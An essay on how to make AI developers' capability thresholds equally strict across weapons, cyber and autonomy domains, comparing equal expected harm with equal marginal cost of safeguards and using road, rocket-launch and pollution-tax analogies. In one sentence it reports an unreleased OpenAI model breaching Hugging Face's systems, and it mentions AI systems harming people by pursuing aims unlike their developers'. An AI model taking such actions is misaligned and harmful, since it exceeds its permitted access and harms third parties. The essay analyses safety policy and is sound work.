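# Equal expected harm or equal marginal cost: two ways to make AI capability thresholds equally strict

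## Capability thresholds and two meanings of equal strictness

AI developers publish safety frameworks, in which they commit to testing their models for dangerous abilities and adding protections when they find these abilities. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards. A threshold "fires" when a model reaches it. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds for severe risks (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

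Thresholds can be based on compute or risk as well as capability. Compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A risk threshold specifies how much harm, at what probability, is too much. Under US aviation guidance, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks nearly that well. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, wrote in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds had become the most common type, as a compromise between what is easy to measure and what matters. Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk and capability thresholds. Companies would first decide how much risk is tolerable, use that to help choose the capability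 that should trigger action, and then mostly test for that capability.

Developers set their thresholds separately for each domain, meaning one family of risks with its own thresholds. Three domains matter here.

The CBRN domain covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cyber domain covers attacks on computer systems. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to run a data-extortion campaign against 17 organisations in one month. The autonomy domain covers AI systems that automate AI research itself, and systems that do harm on their own because their aims differ from their developers'. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite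 its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). That incident belongs to cyber as much as to autonomy, so the domains overlap. Companies also divide them differently. OpenAI, for instance, tracks biological and chemical weapons together and puts nuclear and radiological ones in a separate list of risks it is still researching.

### One threshold in detail

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels in each domain, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology when it can give "novices" meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help has to go beyond what that person could have managed with the tools available in 2021. The worry is that terrorist attacks with familiar agents would become more likely and more frequent. (New agents, of the kind that only an expert could develop, fall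 under Critical.)

Developers test this indirectly, rather than by giving a novice the model and observing the result. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI compared the model's scores on four sets of laboratory questions with those of human experts. On 322 virology troubleshooting problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scored 56%, against a bar of 31% that roughly marks the 80th percentile of experts. On open-ended questions about published lab protocols it scored 41%, below the expert bar of 54%. It cleared three of the four bars, one of them only after OpenAI counted its refusals to answer as correct answers. OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High as a precaution. Deciding whether a model has crossed the written threshold therefore takes a good deal of judgement. It took even more in July 2025, when OpenAI classed ChatGPT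 agent as High, the first of its products in that class according to Fortune (2025). The company conceded in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way.

Once a threshold is triggered, the developer must apply a safeguard package, which is the set of measures the threshold requires, such as misuse filters, access limits, security, monitoring or a pause. For High in biology, OpenAI's framework requires the company to tighten security around the model and to have protections against misuse in place before releasing it to outsiders. At Critical, safeguards must also cover development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

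Astra was the first test of the cyber version of that rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. It paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, strengthened the encryption of the model's weights, and monitored all its tool use. Later that month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training, which it attributed to both Astra and the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has since been rewriting the framework, but it still classified Astra under the existing levels.

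### From capability to harm

Test scores don't measure how much harm a model will cause. A model that can talk a novice through a protocol causes harm only if someone with bad intentions uses it, finds materials and a laboratory, and succeeds. Physical access to these is still a barrier, though not an absolute one, as OpenAI has said.

Expected harm folds these uncertainties into one number: the probability of each harmful outcome times its size, summed, per year. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. Then

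1/10,000 × 100,000 = 10 statistical deaths a year,

where a statistical death is one expected death. If the same model also creates a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a smaller attack that kills 300, that adds three more, for a total of 13. Most years nobody dies at all. The measure gives this gamble the same score as 13 certain deaths every year, and plenty of people would not regard the two as equivalent. It does at least put a rare catastrophe and a steady trickle of damage on one scale. Cyberattacks mostly destroy money, so they need a further conversion from dollars to deaths before they can join the comparison.

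It matters a great deal whether expected harm is counted before or after new safeguards are added. Harm at trigger, written H, is the yearly expected harm that remains under existing safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. H is partly hypothetical, because a developer that keeps its promises never releases the model with only those safeguards. Harm after safeguards is the yearly expected harm that remains once the new safeguard package is in force. If the package has effectiveness e, it removes a fraction e of the expected harm and leaves (1 − e) × H.

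In an invented example, two thresholds could both trigger at an expected harm of H = 10 statistical deaths a year. In biology, the package removes 90% of that harm and leaves one statistical death a year. In cyber, it removes 40% and leaves six. The thresholds are equally strict about when they trigger, but the remaining risk to the public is six times as high in cyber.

Safeguards also impose a yearly cost on society, called the package cost, k. It includes both the developer's spending and lost benefits, such as when a model refuses to answer a biologist's legitimate question. The developer's spending can be large. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

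The average and marginal costs of the same package can be quite different. Suppose an automatic filter costs $3 million a year and averts eight statistical deaths. The developer then adds human review of suspicious accounts, which costs another $6 million and averts one more. The whole package averts nine deaths for $9 million, an average of $1 million each, but the marginal cost, the cost of averting the last unit of harm, is $6 million. Anyone deciding whether the human review was worth adding needs the marginal cost, because the filter would have averted its eight deaths anyway.

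### Two rules and two roads

A developer can make thresholds in different domains equally strict in two natural ways. Under the equal-harm rule, the developer sets every threshold so that harm at trigger equals one common limit, h. Under the equal-marginal-cost rule, the last unit of harm averted costs the same in every domain.

The cost rule rests on what economists call the equimarginal principle. The price of risk, λ, is the common amount that may be spent to avert one unit of expected harm. Koessler and colleagues touch on the choice between the two rules when they list the value judgements behind any risk threshold, which include how much mitigation costs should count. Once h is chosen, those costs don't affect an equal-harm threshold, but they help determine a threshold set by the cost rule.

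To see the difference, suppose a county has two dangerous roads, one along a valley and one over a mountain pass. Traffic on both grows every year, much as AI capability grows from one model to the next, and expected deaths grow with it. A crash barrier would halve the deaths on either road. It would cost $1 million a year in the valley and $8 million a year on the pass, where crews have to anchor it in rock. The county wants to decide now at what point to build each barrier, and to treat the two roads equally.

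One official proposes a common limit of two expected deaths a year. The county puts up a barrier on each road when its expected deaths reach that limit, and each barrier then saves one life a year. Saving that life costs the county $1 million in the valley and $8 million on the pass.

A second official proposes building each barrier once it can avert deaths at a common price of $4 million each. The valley barrier reaches that price at half a death a year, when it would avert a quarter of a death for $1 million. The pass barrier reaches it at four deaths a year, when it would avert two for $8 million. A barrier is worst value when first built, because as traffic grows it prevents more deaths for the same money. That worst-value purchase is the "last unit" whose cost the second official makes equal.

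| | Valley road | Mountain pass |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of barrier | $1 million | $8 million |
| Equal-harm rule: barrier goes up at | 2 deaths a year | 2 deaths a year |
| Cost per death averted at that point | $1 million | $8 million |
| Equal-marginal-cost rule: barrier goes up at | 0.5 deaths a year | 4 deaths a year |
| Cost per death averted at that point | $4 million | $4 million |

Both officials can truthfully say that they treated the roads alike. Drivers on the pass will object that the second plan lets their road become eight times as deadly as the valley road before the county acts. A taxpayer can object to the first plan because the money spent to save one life on the pass would have saved several in the valley, had the county built there sooner. Both objections are arithmetically correct. Changing the limit or the price would not remove the disagreement. At $2 million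 per death, for example, the cost rule would require a barrier at one death a year in the valley and eight on the pass, still a factor of eight apart. The officials would agree if the barriers cost the same. At $4 million each, both plans would put up both barriers at two deaths a year.

### Why the wording does not settle it

The wording of the frameworks gives little indication of which kind of equality developers have in mind, or even whether one domain's threshold is stricter than another's. Each threshold describes what a model can do in a particular domain. In one developer's set, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, the CBRN threshold is enabling a non-expert to make and deploy a weapon, and the cyber threshold is enabling a moderately skilled attacker to find valuable new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is a productivity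 gain equivalent to giving every one of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. I doubt anyone could estimate deaths per year from any of these descriptions.

The frameworks do partly specify the size of the harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and it applies that definition in every domain. But size without probability does not determine expected harm. An event that kills 5,000 people contributes five expected deaths a year if its yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, and 500 if its chance is 1 in 10. Google's cyber threshold does refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no figure, as the table of developers' thresholds in Jackson and colleagues' paper shows.

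Without numbers, people judge strictness by impression. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's High threshold for cyber "pretty vague" and its Critical one "extremely high". Those descriptions may well be fair, but they don't help readers compare either threshold with its counterpart in biology.

The order in which models reach the thresholds also doesn't show whether the thresholds are equally strict. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and found it below High in cyber. By September 2026 Astra had reached Critical in cyber but was still at High in biology and below High in self-improvement. A lower Critical threshold in cyber than in biology would produce that pattern, but so would equally strict thresholds if models improved faster at hacking than at virology.

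## Setting every threshold at the same expected harm

The equal-harm rule works back from a limit on harm to a test score, and Koessler and colleagues gave an early full account of how to do this for AI. First, someone sets a risk limit. Ideally this is a regulator, because a company has a weaker claim to decide what risks other people should bear. The developer then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to harm, and uses it to estimate how capable an AI system would have to be for expected harm to reach the limit. The developer sets the capability threshold at that level.

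In symbols, the developer looks for the capability c at which expected harm under existing safeguards, H(c), reaches h. The function H(c) differs from domain to domain, but h does not:

H(CBRN) = H(cyber) = H(autonomy) = h.

Suppose each threshold is set at ten extra expected deaths a year (all the numbers here are invented). In biology, two groups a year attempt an attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. A model that raises the chance to 6 in 10,000 adds 2 × 5/10,000 × 10,000 = 10 deaths a year. In cyber, criminals attack 1,000 hospitals a year, 10% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes half a death on average. A model that raises the success rate to 12% adds 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 deaths a year. So a model reaches the biology threshold when it makes attackers six times as likely to succeed, but reaches the cyber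 threshold when it makes them only a fifth more likely to succeed. Anyone who compared those increases without doing the arithmetic would think the biology threshold was much laxer.

The developer still has to turn a success rate into a test. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, suggest surveying experts. A panel could say, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large listed company rose by ten percentage points. A set of such tasks would then form a test whose results correspond to real-world success rates. They concede that such links are hard to establish with current methods.

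This difficulty is why Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform capability thresholds but not to determine them. A company might find that one of its thresholds allows too much risk and still keep it, because the capability has large benefits or the risk estimate looks unreliable. They also found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause a disaster, and seldom how likely one was. This can make thresholds too strict, since the people who would misuse a model may never get access to it.

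### What happens after the threshold fires

Campos and colleagues extend the limit to what comes after the trigger. They pair each capability threshold with a minimum standard for safeguards, chosen so that the remaining risk stays within the developer's tolerance. In the terms used here, the safeguard package must satisfy

(1 − e) × H ≤ h, or e ≥ 1 − h/H.

At the trigger, H equals h, and the existing safeguards are only just good enough. If a later model would cause 50 deaths a year without new safeguards, and the limit is ten, the package has to remove at least 80% of the harm. At 1,000 deaths, it has to remove 99%. A developer that can't achieve this has to stop development until it can. This version gives the public a stronger guarantee than equal triggers alone, because it also limits the harm that remains once the new safeguards are in place.

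Campos and colleagues, however, allow the limit to differ between domains. They treat the total tolerance as a fixed budget that a developer can divide among domains as it likes, with expert advice. A company that wants to build a strong coding model might allocate more of its budget to cyber risk and less to everything else.

*Risk Tiers*, by Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), cites the 2024 paper, and Jonas Schuett is an author of both. It proposes several levels of expected harm, each with its own required safeguards. Caputo and colleagues think cyber is the best place to start, because organisations already report attacks and small harms will probably appear before large ones, so forecasters will have something to check their models against.

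Practice has moved more slowly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists two relevant problems as unsolved: how to tie the limits to actual harms, and how to keep risks comparable when developers measure them differently.

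### When are two limits equal?

Setting the same number for two domains makes their limits equal only if the developer also counts harm the same way in both. The counting can become inconsistent in several ways.

Setting thresholds at the same expected harm requires a common unit. Campos and colleagues suggest measuring cyber risks in economic damage and biological risks in casualties. These are natural units, but comparing them requires putting a dollar value on a death. Suppose a model causes $100 million of cyber damage a year. That is equivalent to 10 statistical deaths at $10 million per death, or 20 at $5 million. If the common limit is set in deaths, halving the value per death halves the cyber damage needed to reach the threshold but leaves the biology threshold unchanged.

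The developer next needs a baseline against which to measure added harm. For dangers that already exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to count only the increase that AI causes. The increase has to be measured in absolute terms because, as they point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows this approach, estimating each scenario first without language models, largely from historical frequencies, and then with them. Loss of control has no such baseline, because without AI there is nothing to lose control of, so all of the harm counts as added.

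Developers don't agree on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes four baselines in use or under discussion: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models. At least six companies refer to competitors' models in their frameworks, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI, for instance, says it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

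If the baseline moves with each new model, total harm can keep growing without any model exceeding the limit. Suppose the limit is ten deaths a year and each new model adds eight to the total. No model exceeds the limit when compared with its predecessor, but compared with a world without AI, the second model exceeds it with 16 deaths, and by the fifth the total is 40. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reports that developers are inconsistent in specifying which of these comparisons they make. If a developer used a fixed date as its baseline in biology and its own last model in cyber, the same h would limit the total harm added since that date in biology but hardly constrain total harm in cyber.

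The comparison also depends on the period over which harm is counted. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies because it fits the business cycle, but they note that a biological weapon can take several years to develop. A criminal can use a hacking tool on the day it is released. A 12-month window would therefore count most of the cyber harm from a new model and perhaps none of the biological harm. The developer could fix this by counting all the future harm that results from one year's use, whenever it occurs.

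It must also be clear whose models the limit covers. Caputo and colleagues observe that debates about AI risk tend to examine one company at a time, although society bears the risk from all of them together. If five developers each stay just below ten deaths a year, the public could face nearly 50. The multiplier may differ between domains. Fraud and other common cybercrime may grow with every additional model that criminals can use. A terrorist group needs only one good model, so a fifth one of similar ability might add little. Equal limits per model would then permit quite different total harm in each domain. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for monitoring AI risk continuously, likewise treats risk as changing with a system's deployment rather than as a fixed property of the model.

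### How finely to divide the risks: rocket launches

If a regulator sets the same limit, h, for each category, the total risk allowed rises with the number of categories. With one limit each for CBRN, cyber and autonomy, the public may face up to 3h in total. If the developer splits CBRN into chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, there are six categories and the total rises to 6h, even though h is the same. Koessler and colleagues conclude that narrower categories need stricter limits, and illustrate this with US rocket launches.

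The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, used to set separate limits for three hazards to the public: falling debris, toxic release, and blast waves that travel far from the explosion. Each hazard could cause at most 30 expected casualties per million launches, meaning 30 deaths or serious injuries on average. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety calculates that 33 launches a year at that limit would produce about one casualty in 1,000 years.

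The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 per million for all three hazards together. The old limits of 30 per million each added up to 90, so the total hardly changed, but the set of permitted launches did, as these invented cases show.

| Expected casualties per million launches | Debris | Toxic release | Blast | Total | Three limits of 30 | One limit of 100 |
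|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch A | 29 | 29 | 29 | 87 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Launch B | 40 | 1 | 1 | 42 | Needs a waiver | Allowed |
| Launch C | 60 | 40 | 40 | 140 | Needs a waiver | Allowed after rounding |

Launch B is less than half as dangerous as launch A, yet only B would have needed a waiver under the old rule. Separate equal limits can stop the safer of two activities because its risk is concentrated in one category. The same could happen with AI. If the limit were ten expected deaths per domain, a model with 11 in cyber and none elsewhere would cross it, while a model with nine in each of three domains, 27 in all, would not.

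Launch C passes because the FAA wrote the new limit to one significant figure, so anything up to 149 per million rounds down to 100. ACTA, a firm that has built tools for calculating launch risk, objected that the difference between 100 and 149 was "real and significant". The FAA replied that nobody could estimate the risk precisely enough for the difference to mean anything. Even after the Delta II rocket had flown 227 times with nine failures, valid methods gave estimates from under 2% to over 4% for its chance of failure on one mission.

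AI developers have no record comparable to 227 launches. Getting the expected harm at two AI thresholds equal to within a factor of ten is probably the best anyone can now do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to leave margins of safety for such uncertainty, which complicates the equality further. If a developer divides its limit by ten in biology, where it trusts its estimates least, and by two in cyber, its best estimates of expected harm at the two thresholds will differ fivefold, even though it is aiming at the same h.

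Limits for individuals had a similar problem. The FAA allowed any one member of the public a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty. For rockets that fly once, this limit applied separately to each of three hazards, while for reusable vehicles it applied to the whole mission. The standards therefore differed by up to a factor of three, and ACTA complained that they were inconsistent. The FAA kept them in 2016, but the current rule, the eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, combines the three hazards for individuals too.

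### The same expected harm from different disasters

Even if the developer settles all of this, expected harm doesn't distinguish a smaller, more likely disaster from a larger, rarer one. A 1 in 100 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a million deaths both give ten expected deaths a year, so the equal-harm rule treats them alike.

Safety regulators often use a graph that distinguishes them. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is F, usually the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Both axes normally run in powers of ten. The first risk above is a flat line at 1 in 100 that stops at 1,000 deaths. The second is lower, at 1 in 100,000, but continues to a million. Adding up F at every whole number of deaths gives the expected deaths per year, which is ten in both cases. The equal-harm rule therefore fixes this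 sum but not the shape of the curve.

A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and require the whole curve to stay below it. The slope of the limit reflects the regulator's attitude to large disasters. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold whenever deaths rise tenfold, the regulator is treating accidents with equal expected deaths alike. The Dutch nuclear limit is steeper. According to Koessler and colleagues, it caps the probability of an accident with 10 × N deaths at 1/100,000 divided by N², which is 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100, and 1 in a billion for 1,000. With each tenfold increase in deaths, the accident's permitted contribution to expected deaths falls to a tenth.

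With that slope, the two risks above are far from equal. If a 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths were just tolerable, a million deaths would be tolerable only at a chance of 1 in 100 million, a thousandth of the probability in the example.

Regulators disagree about the level of these limits as well as the slope. A survey by Ehrhart and colleagues, cited by Koessler and colleagues, found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million in British rules on transporting dangerous substances to 1 in 100 billion in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. Limits on the risk to a single person vary less, and many regulators use 1 in a million per year.

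US launch rules limit expected casualties and separately require operators to protect the public against large accidents, or "high consequence" events. Operators can meet the second requirement by using a system that aborts the flight, by showing that the vehicle is reliable enough, or by showing that any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. This last calculation leaves out the probability of failure, so an unlikely failure over a city can pass the limit on expected casualties and still require further protection. An AI developer using the equal-harm rule could likewise set a common h and add a limit on the largest disasters.

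### Harms without a common unit

A more basic objection is that deaths, economic losses and loss of control over AI cannot be put on one scale. Caputo and colleagues partly agree. They say that the severity of losing control is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much, and that damage to fundamental rights seems inherently qualitative. For such risks, they would define levels by scenarios instead of numbers. As a compromise, Campos and colleagues suggest that the developer describe the harm in words but cap its probability, for example at a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

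These are sensible ways to set a limit within one domain, but they don't show whether it is as strict as the limit in another. A developer that refuses to convert between harms still ends up with an implicit exchange rate. If it allows $5 million of expected cyber damage and one expected death from biological weapons a year, and calls the limits equally strict, it has valued a death at $5 million. It may as well state that figure so people can dispute it.

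The objection also applies to the equal-marginal-cost rule, so it is not a reason to prefer that rule. Equalising the cost of averting a unit of harm across domains requires deciding what a unit is.

### The case for equal harm

The rule is attractive because it puts the people exposed to the risk first. They did not choose the developer's technology, and it makes no difference to them whether protection is cheap or expensive. With a common h, a developer cannot leave the public exposed to ten times as much expected harm in biology as in cyber on the grounds that biological safeguards cost more. But h limits the total expected harm across everyone, so a threshold can meet the limit while most of the danger falls on one town or one group of workers. This is why launch rules also limit the risk to each individual.

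Developers can also set the limit in advance, without knowing which safeguards will exist or what they will cost. Koessler and colleagues think this matters because companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that whatever risk they have found is acceptable. A regulator that sets only the limit leaves companies free to look for cheaper ways to meet it.

A company that cannot change h may still be tempted to persuade itself that H is small. Koessler and colleagues suggest using separate assessors, with one estimating how much a model helps with acquiring a biological agent, another with producing more of it, and another with releasing it. No single assessor would then control the final figure. Regulators could also check the estimates, although this would take considerable expertise.

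Koessler and colleagues also claim that setting risk limits at the same level in different domains leads to a "consistent allocation of safety resources". Capability thresholds set without risk estimates may accidentally correspond to different levels of risk, and companies may then put too much effort into one domain and too little into another. They concede that a company could get the same benefit without any limit, by estimating the risks and allocating its resources consistently. It is also unclear whether equal limits would produce a consistent allocation. On the county's two roads, equal limits made saving a life eight times as expensive on the pass as in the valley. Whether the claim holds for AI depends on what safeguards cost and how well they work.

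## Equalizing the cost of each unit of risk reduced

Koessler and colleagues expected that setting equal limits would allocate safety resources consistently. Economists test consistency more directly by asking whether moving a dollar from one domain to another would lower total harm. If it would, the original allocation was wasteful.

### Moving a dollar between domains

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has $24 million a year for safeguards and splits it evenly between biology and cyber. In each domain, it first buys the safeguards that cost least per death averted, so averting each further death costs more. At this split, averting one more statistical death would cost $8.5 million in biology and $4.9 million in cyber.

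If the developer now moves $1 million from biology to cyber, it averts about 0.12 fewer deaths in biology and 0.20 more in cyber, so total harm falls at no extra cost. It can repeat the move, but each further $1 million gives up slightly more protection in biology and buys slightly less in cyber. Moving money stops reducing total harm when averting one more death would cost the same in both domains, which in this example is $6 million.

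| Way of splitting $24 million | Spent on biology | Spent on cyber | Deaths averted in total | Cost of the next death averted, biology | Cost of the next death averted, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spending | $12 million | $12 million | 7.7 | $8.5 million | $4.9 million |
| Equal deaths averted | $18 million | $6 million | 6.9 | $10.4 million | $3.5 million |
| Equal marginal cost | $6 million | $18 million | 8.0 | $6 million | $6 million |

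The improvement over equal spending is small in this case. It would be larger if the costs in the two domains differed more.

The same argument can be written as a constrained minimization. Let xᵢ be yearly spending on safeguards in domain i, Hᵢ(xᵢ) the expected harm that remains there, and B the budget. The developer wants to

minimize H₁(x₁) + … + Hₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + … + xₙ = B.

The standard method attaches a multiplier, μ, to the budget constraint:

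L = ΣHᵢ(xᵢ) + μ(Σxᵢ − B).

Setting the derivative with respect to each xᵢ to zero gives

−Hᵢ′(xᵢ) = μ in every domain.

The left side is the harm that the last dollar averts in domain i, and it must equal the same number, μ, in every domain. The price of risk, λ = 1/μ, is the cost of averting the last unit of harm.

In the example, averting *a* deaths a year costs $1.5*a*² million in biology and $0.5*a*² million in cyber, so the marginal costs are $3*a* million and $*a* million per death. These are equal when the developer averts three times as many deaths in cyber as in biology. With $24 million, it can avert two in biology and six in cyber. Then λ is $6 million per death and the multiplier μ is one-sixth of a death per million dollars, so adding $1 million to the budget would avert about another sixth of a death.

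A regulator could instead fix the total level of harm and minimize the cost of reaching it. The condition is the same, but the multiplier is now λ itself.

### When the argument holds

Equalizing marginal costs reliably achieves the greatest risk reduction for a given budget only if marginal costs rise as risk is reduced. Suppose that in each of two domains the first $5 million mostly pays to set up a monitoring system and prevents one death, while the next $5 million extends the system and prevents four more. A developer that splits $10 million evenly has equal marginal costs and prevents two deaths, but putting all the money into either domain would prevent five. Safeguards with high set-up costs may well follow this pattern.

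The risks must also be independent, meaning that spending in one domain doesn't change the harm in others. This condition fails if attackers switch to whichever domain is less protected.

The calculus assumes that the developer can add safeguards in small amounts. It can do this with human review of suspicious accounts, but a pause is closer to all or nothing. When safeguards come in large, indivisible packages, the developer can bring marginal costs close together but can seldom make them equal. It can bring them closer by introducing a package earlier or later as capabilities grow, as the county did with its crash barriers.

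Finally, equalizing marginal costs works only if every domain warrants some spending. If λ is $6 million and the cheapest protection against radiological weapons costs $20 million per death averted, the developer should spend nothing on that protection. Marginal costs then remain unequal, and moving money into that domain would avert fewer deaths overall.

### One price for pollution

Economists have already worked out much of this for pollution. In *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, Baumol and Oates (1971) imagine a city that wants to halve its sulphur dioxide emissions. It could order every factory to cut emissions by half. But suppose cutting one more tonne costs, say, $100 at factory A and $1,000 at factory B. If A cuts one tonne more and B one tonne less, total emissions stay the same and the overall cost falls by $900.

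The regulator would need to know every factory's costs to assign the cheapest set of cuts directly. Baumol and Oates instead propose a tax on each tonne emitted, which the regulator raises until emissions have halved. If the tax is $400, each factory saves money by making every cut that costs less than $400 per tonne and paying the tax on its remaining emissions. All the factories therefore stop at the same marginal cost, and the regulator only has to measure emissions. This works even if the factories don't maximize profits, as long as they minimize the cost of whatever they produce.

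Regulators may also not know which technology is cheapest and so may prescribe an expensive one, whereas a price gives each firm a reason to look for something better, as Fullerton (2001) points out. In one case that Baumol and Oates cite, a uniform tax would have met a water-quality target at about half the cost of direct controls.

The drawback is that some pollution stays near its source. Factory B's cuts are expensive, so it will keep emitting most of its sulphur dioxide, and people nearby will breathe more of it than if every factory had cut by half.

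### Where the price comes from

Equalizing marginal costs does not determine how high λ should be, so a developer can treat its domains consistently and still spend far too little on all of them. The developer in the example reached $6 million per death averted only because its budget was $24 million. With a budget of $6 million, it would have equalized its marginal costs at $3 million per death and averted four deaths instead of eight.

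Baumol and Oates acknowledged the same gap in their scheme. Nobody could measure the damage from pollution well enough to calculate the ideal level, so they proposed that the authorities choose "somewhat arbitrary" standards and use the tax to meet them cheaply. Berta describes in *Efficiency without Optimality* how this proposal and tradable pollution permits both emerged in the late 1960s as ways to meet a predetermined standard at low cost.

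Cost-benefit analysis sets λ at the value of averting one unit of harm and recommends every safeguard that costs less per unit. For deaths, the usual measure is the value per statistical life, which *Fatality Risk Regulation* (Hammitt and Treich, 2021) defines as the rate at which a person would trade wealth for a small reduction in the risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death.

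The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services uses $13.6 million in 2024 dollars (*Standard RIA Values 2025*, 2025). At $14.2 million per death averted, the developer in the example should raise its budget from $24 million to about $134 million, which would avert about 19 deaths a year instead of eight. Both budgets satisfy the equal-marginal-cost rule, and only cost-benefit analysis gives a reason to prefer the larger one.

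People's willingness to pay varies with income. In one sample of American workers, it implied a value per statistical life of $5.5 million at the 10th percentile of wages and $34.8 million at the 90th. Agencies still nearly always use one figure for everyone, and the public seems to insist on it. In a 2003 analysis of air pollution, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) valued the lives of people aged 65 and over at 37% less, then dropped the idea after an outcry. More recently, the agency has moved away from putting a dollar value on lives in some of its work. Ellickson (January 2026), in *EPA Cuts People Out of the Picture*, criticized it for no longer doing so for lives saved by reducing pollution.

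The $14.2 million figure is also meant for small risks. Hammitt and Treich note that it far exceeds most people's wealth, so hardly anyone could pay it to escape certain death, and perhaps no sum would persuade a person to accept certain death. The figure is a reasonable guide for an AI model that adds one in a million to everyone's yearly risk of dying. But nobody's choices support multiplying it by the expected deaths from a loss of control that has a 10% chance of killing everyone.

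Actual regulations do not come close to equalizing the cost per life saved. In 1984, *The Market for Risk* put that cost at $3,600 for reducing radiation from X-ray machines and about $1 billion for better disposal of civilian nuclear waste.

### A single price on AI risk

A government could apply the pollution tax to AI by charging developers $14.2 million for each statistical death it expects their models to cause in a year. A developer whose model had ten expected deaths in biology and five in cyber would owe $213 million. The developer would adopt any safeguard, in either domain, that averted deaths for less than $14.2 million each, and pay tax on the remaining harm. If every developer faced the same tax, the marginal cost of averting a death would be equal across companies as well as domains.

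A government can't measure expected harm directly. A city that taxes pollution can measure its air and raise the tax if it turns out to be too low, but a year without a biological attack gives a government very little evidence about whether the chance of one was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The government would have to base the tax on an estimate, and every developer would want that estimate to be low. If the estimate were right in cyber but ten times too low in biology, developers would in effect face a price of $14.2 million per death in cyber and $1.42 million in biology.

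Liability does not require the official estimate, because the developer pays for harm after it happens. A developer that expects to pay in full has the same incentive as under the tax. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $1.42 trillion judgment, for 100,000 deaths at $14.2 million each, costs it an average of $142 million a year. But few companies could pay $1.42 trillion. One with $100 billion would go bankrupt after paying about 7% of the judgment, or $1 million per death, so it would have no financial reason to spend more than that to avert each death from such an attack.

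The same company could pay in full for a cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage. Liability would therefore make it spend up to the full value of the harm on preventing moderate cyberattacks, but only a fourteenth of that value on preventing the worst biological attacks. The law would set the same price for all risks, but bankruptcy would lower that price most for the largest disasters. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, although insurers' funds are limited too. An annual tax avoids this problem because a company that could never pay $1.42 trillion can afford $142 million a year.

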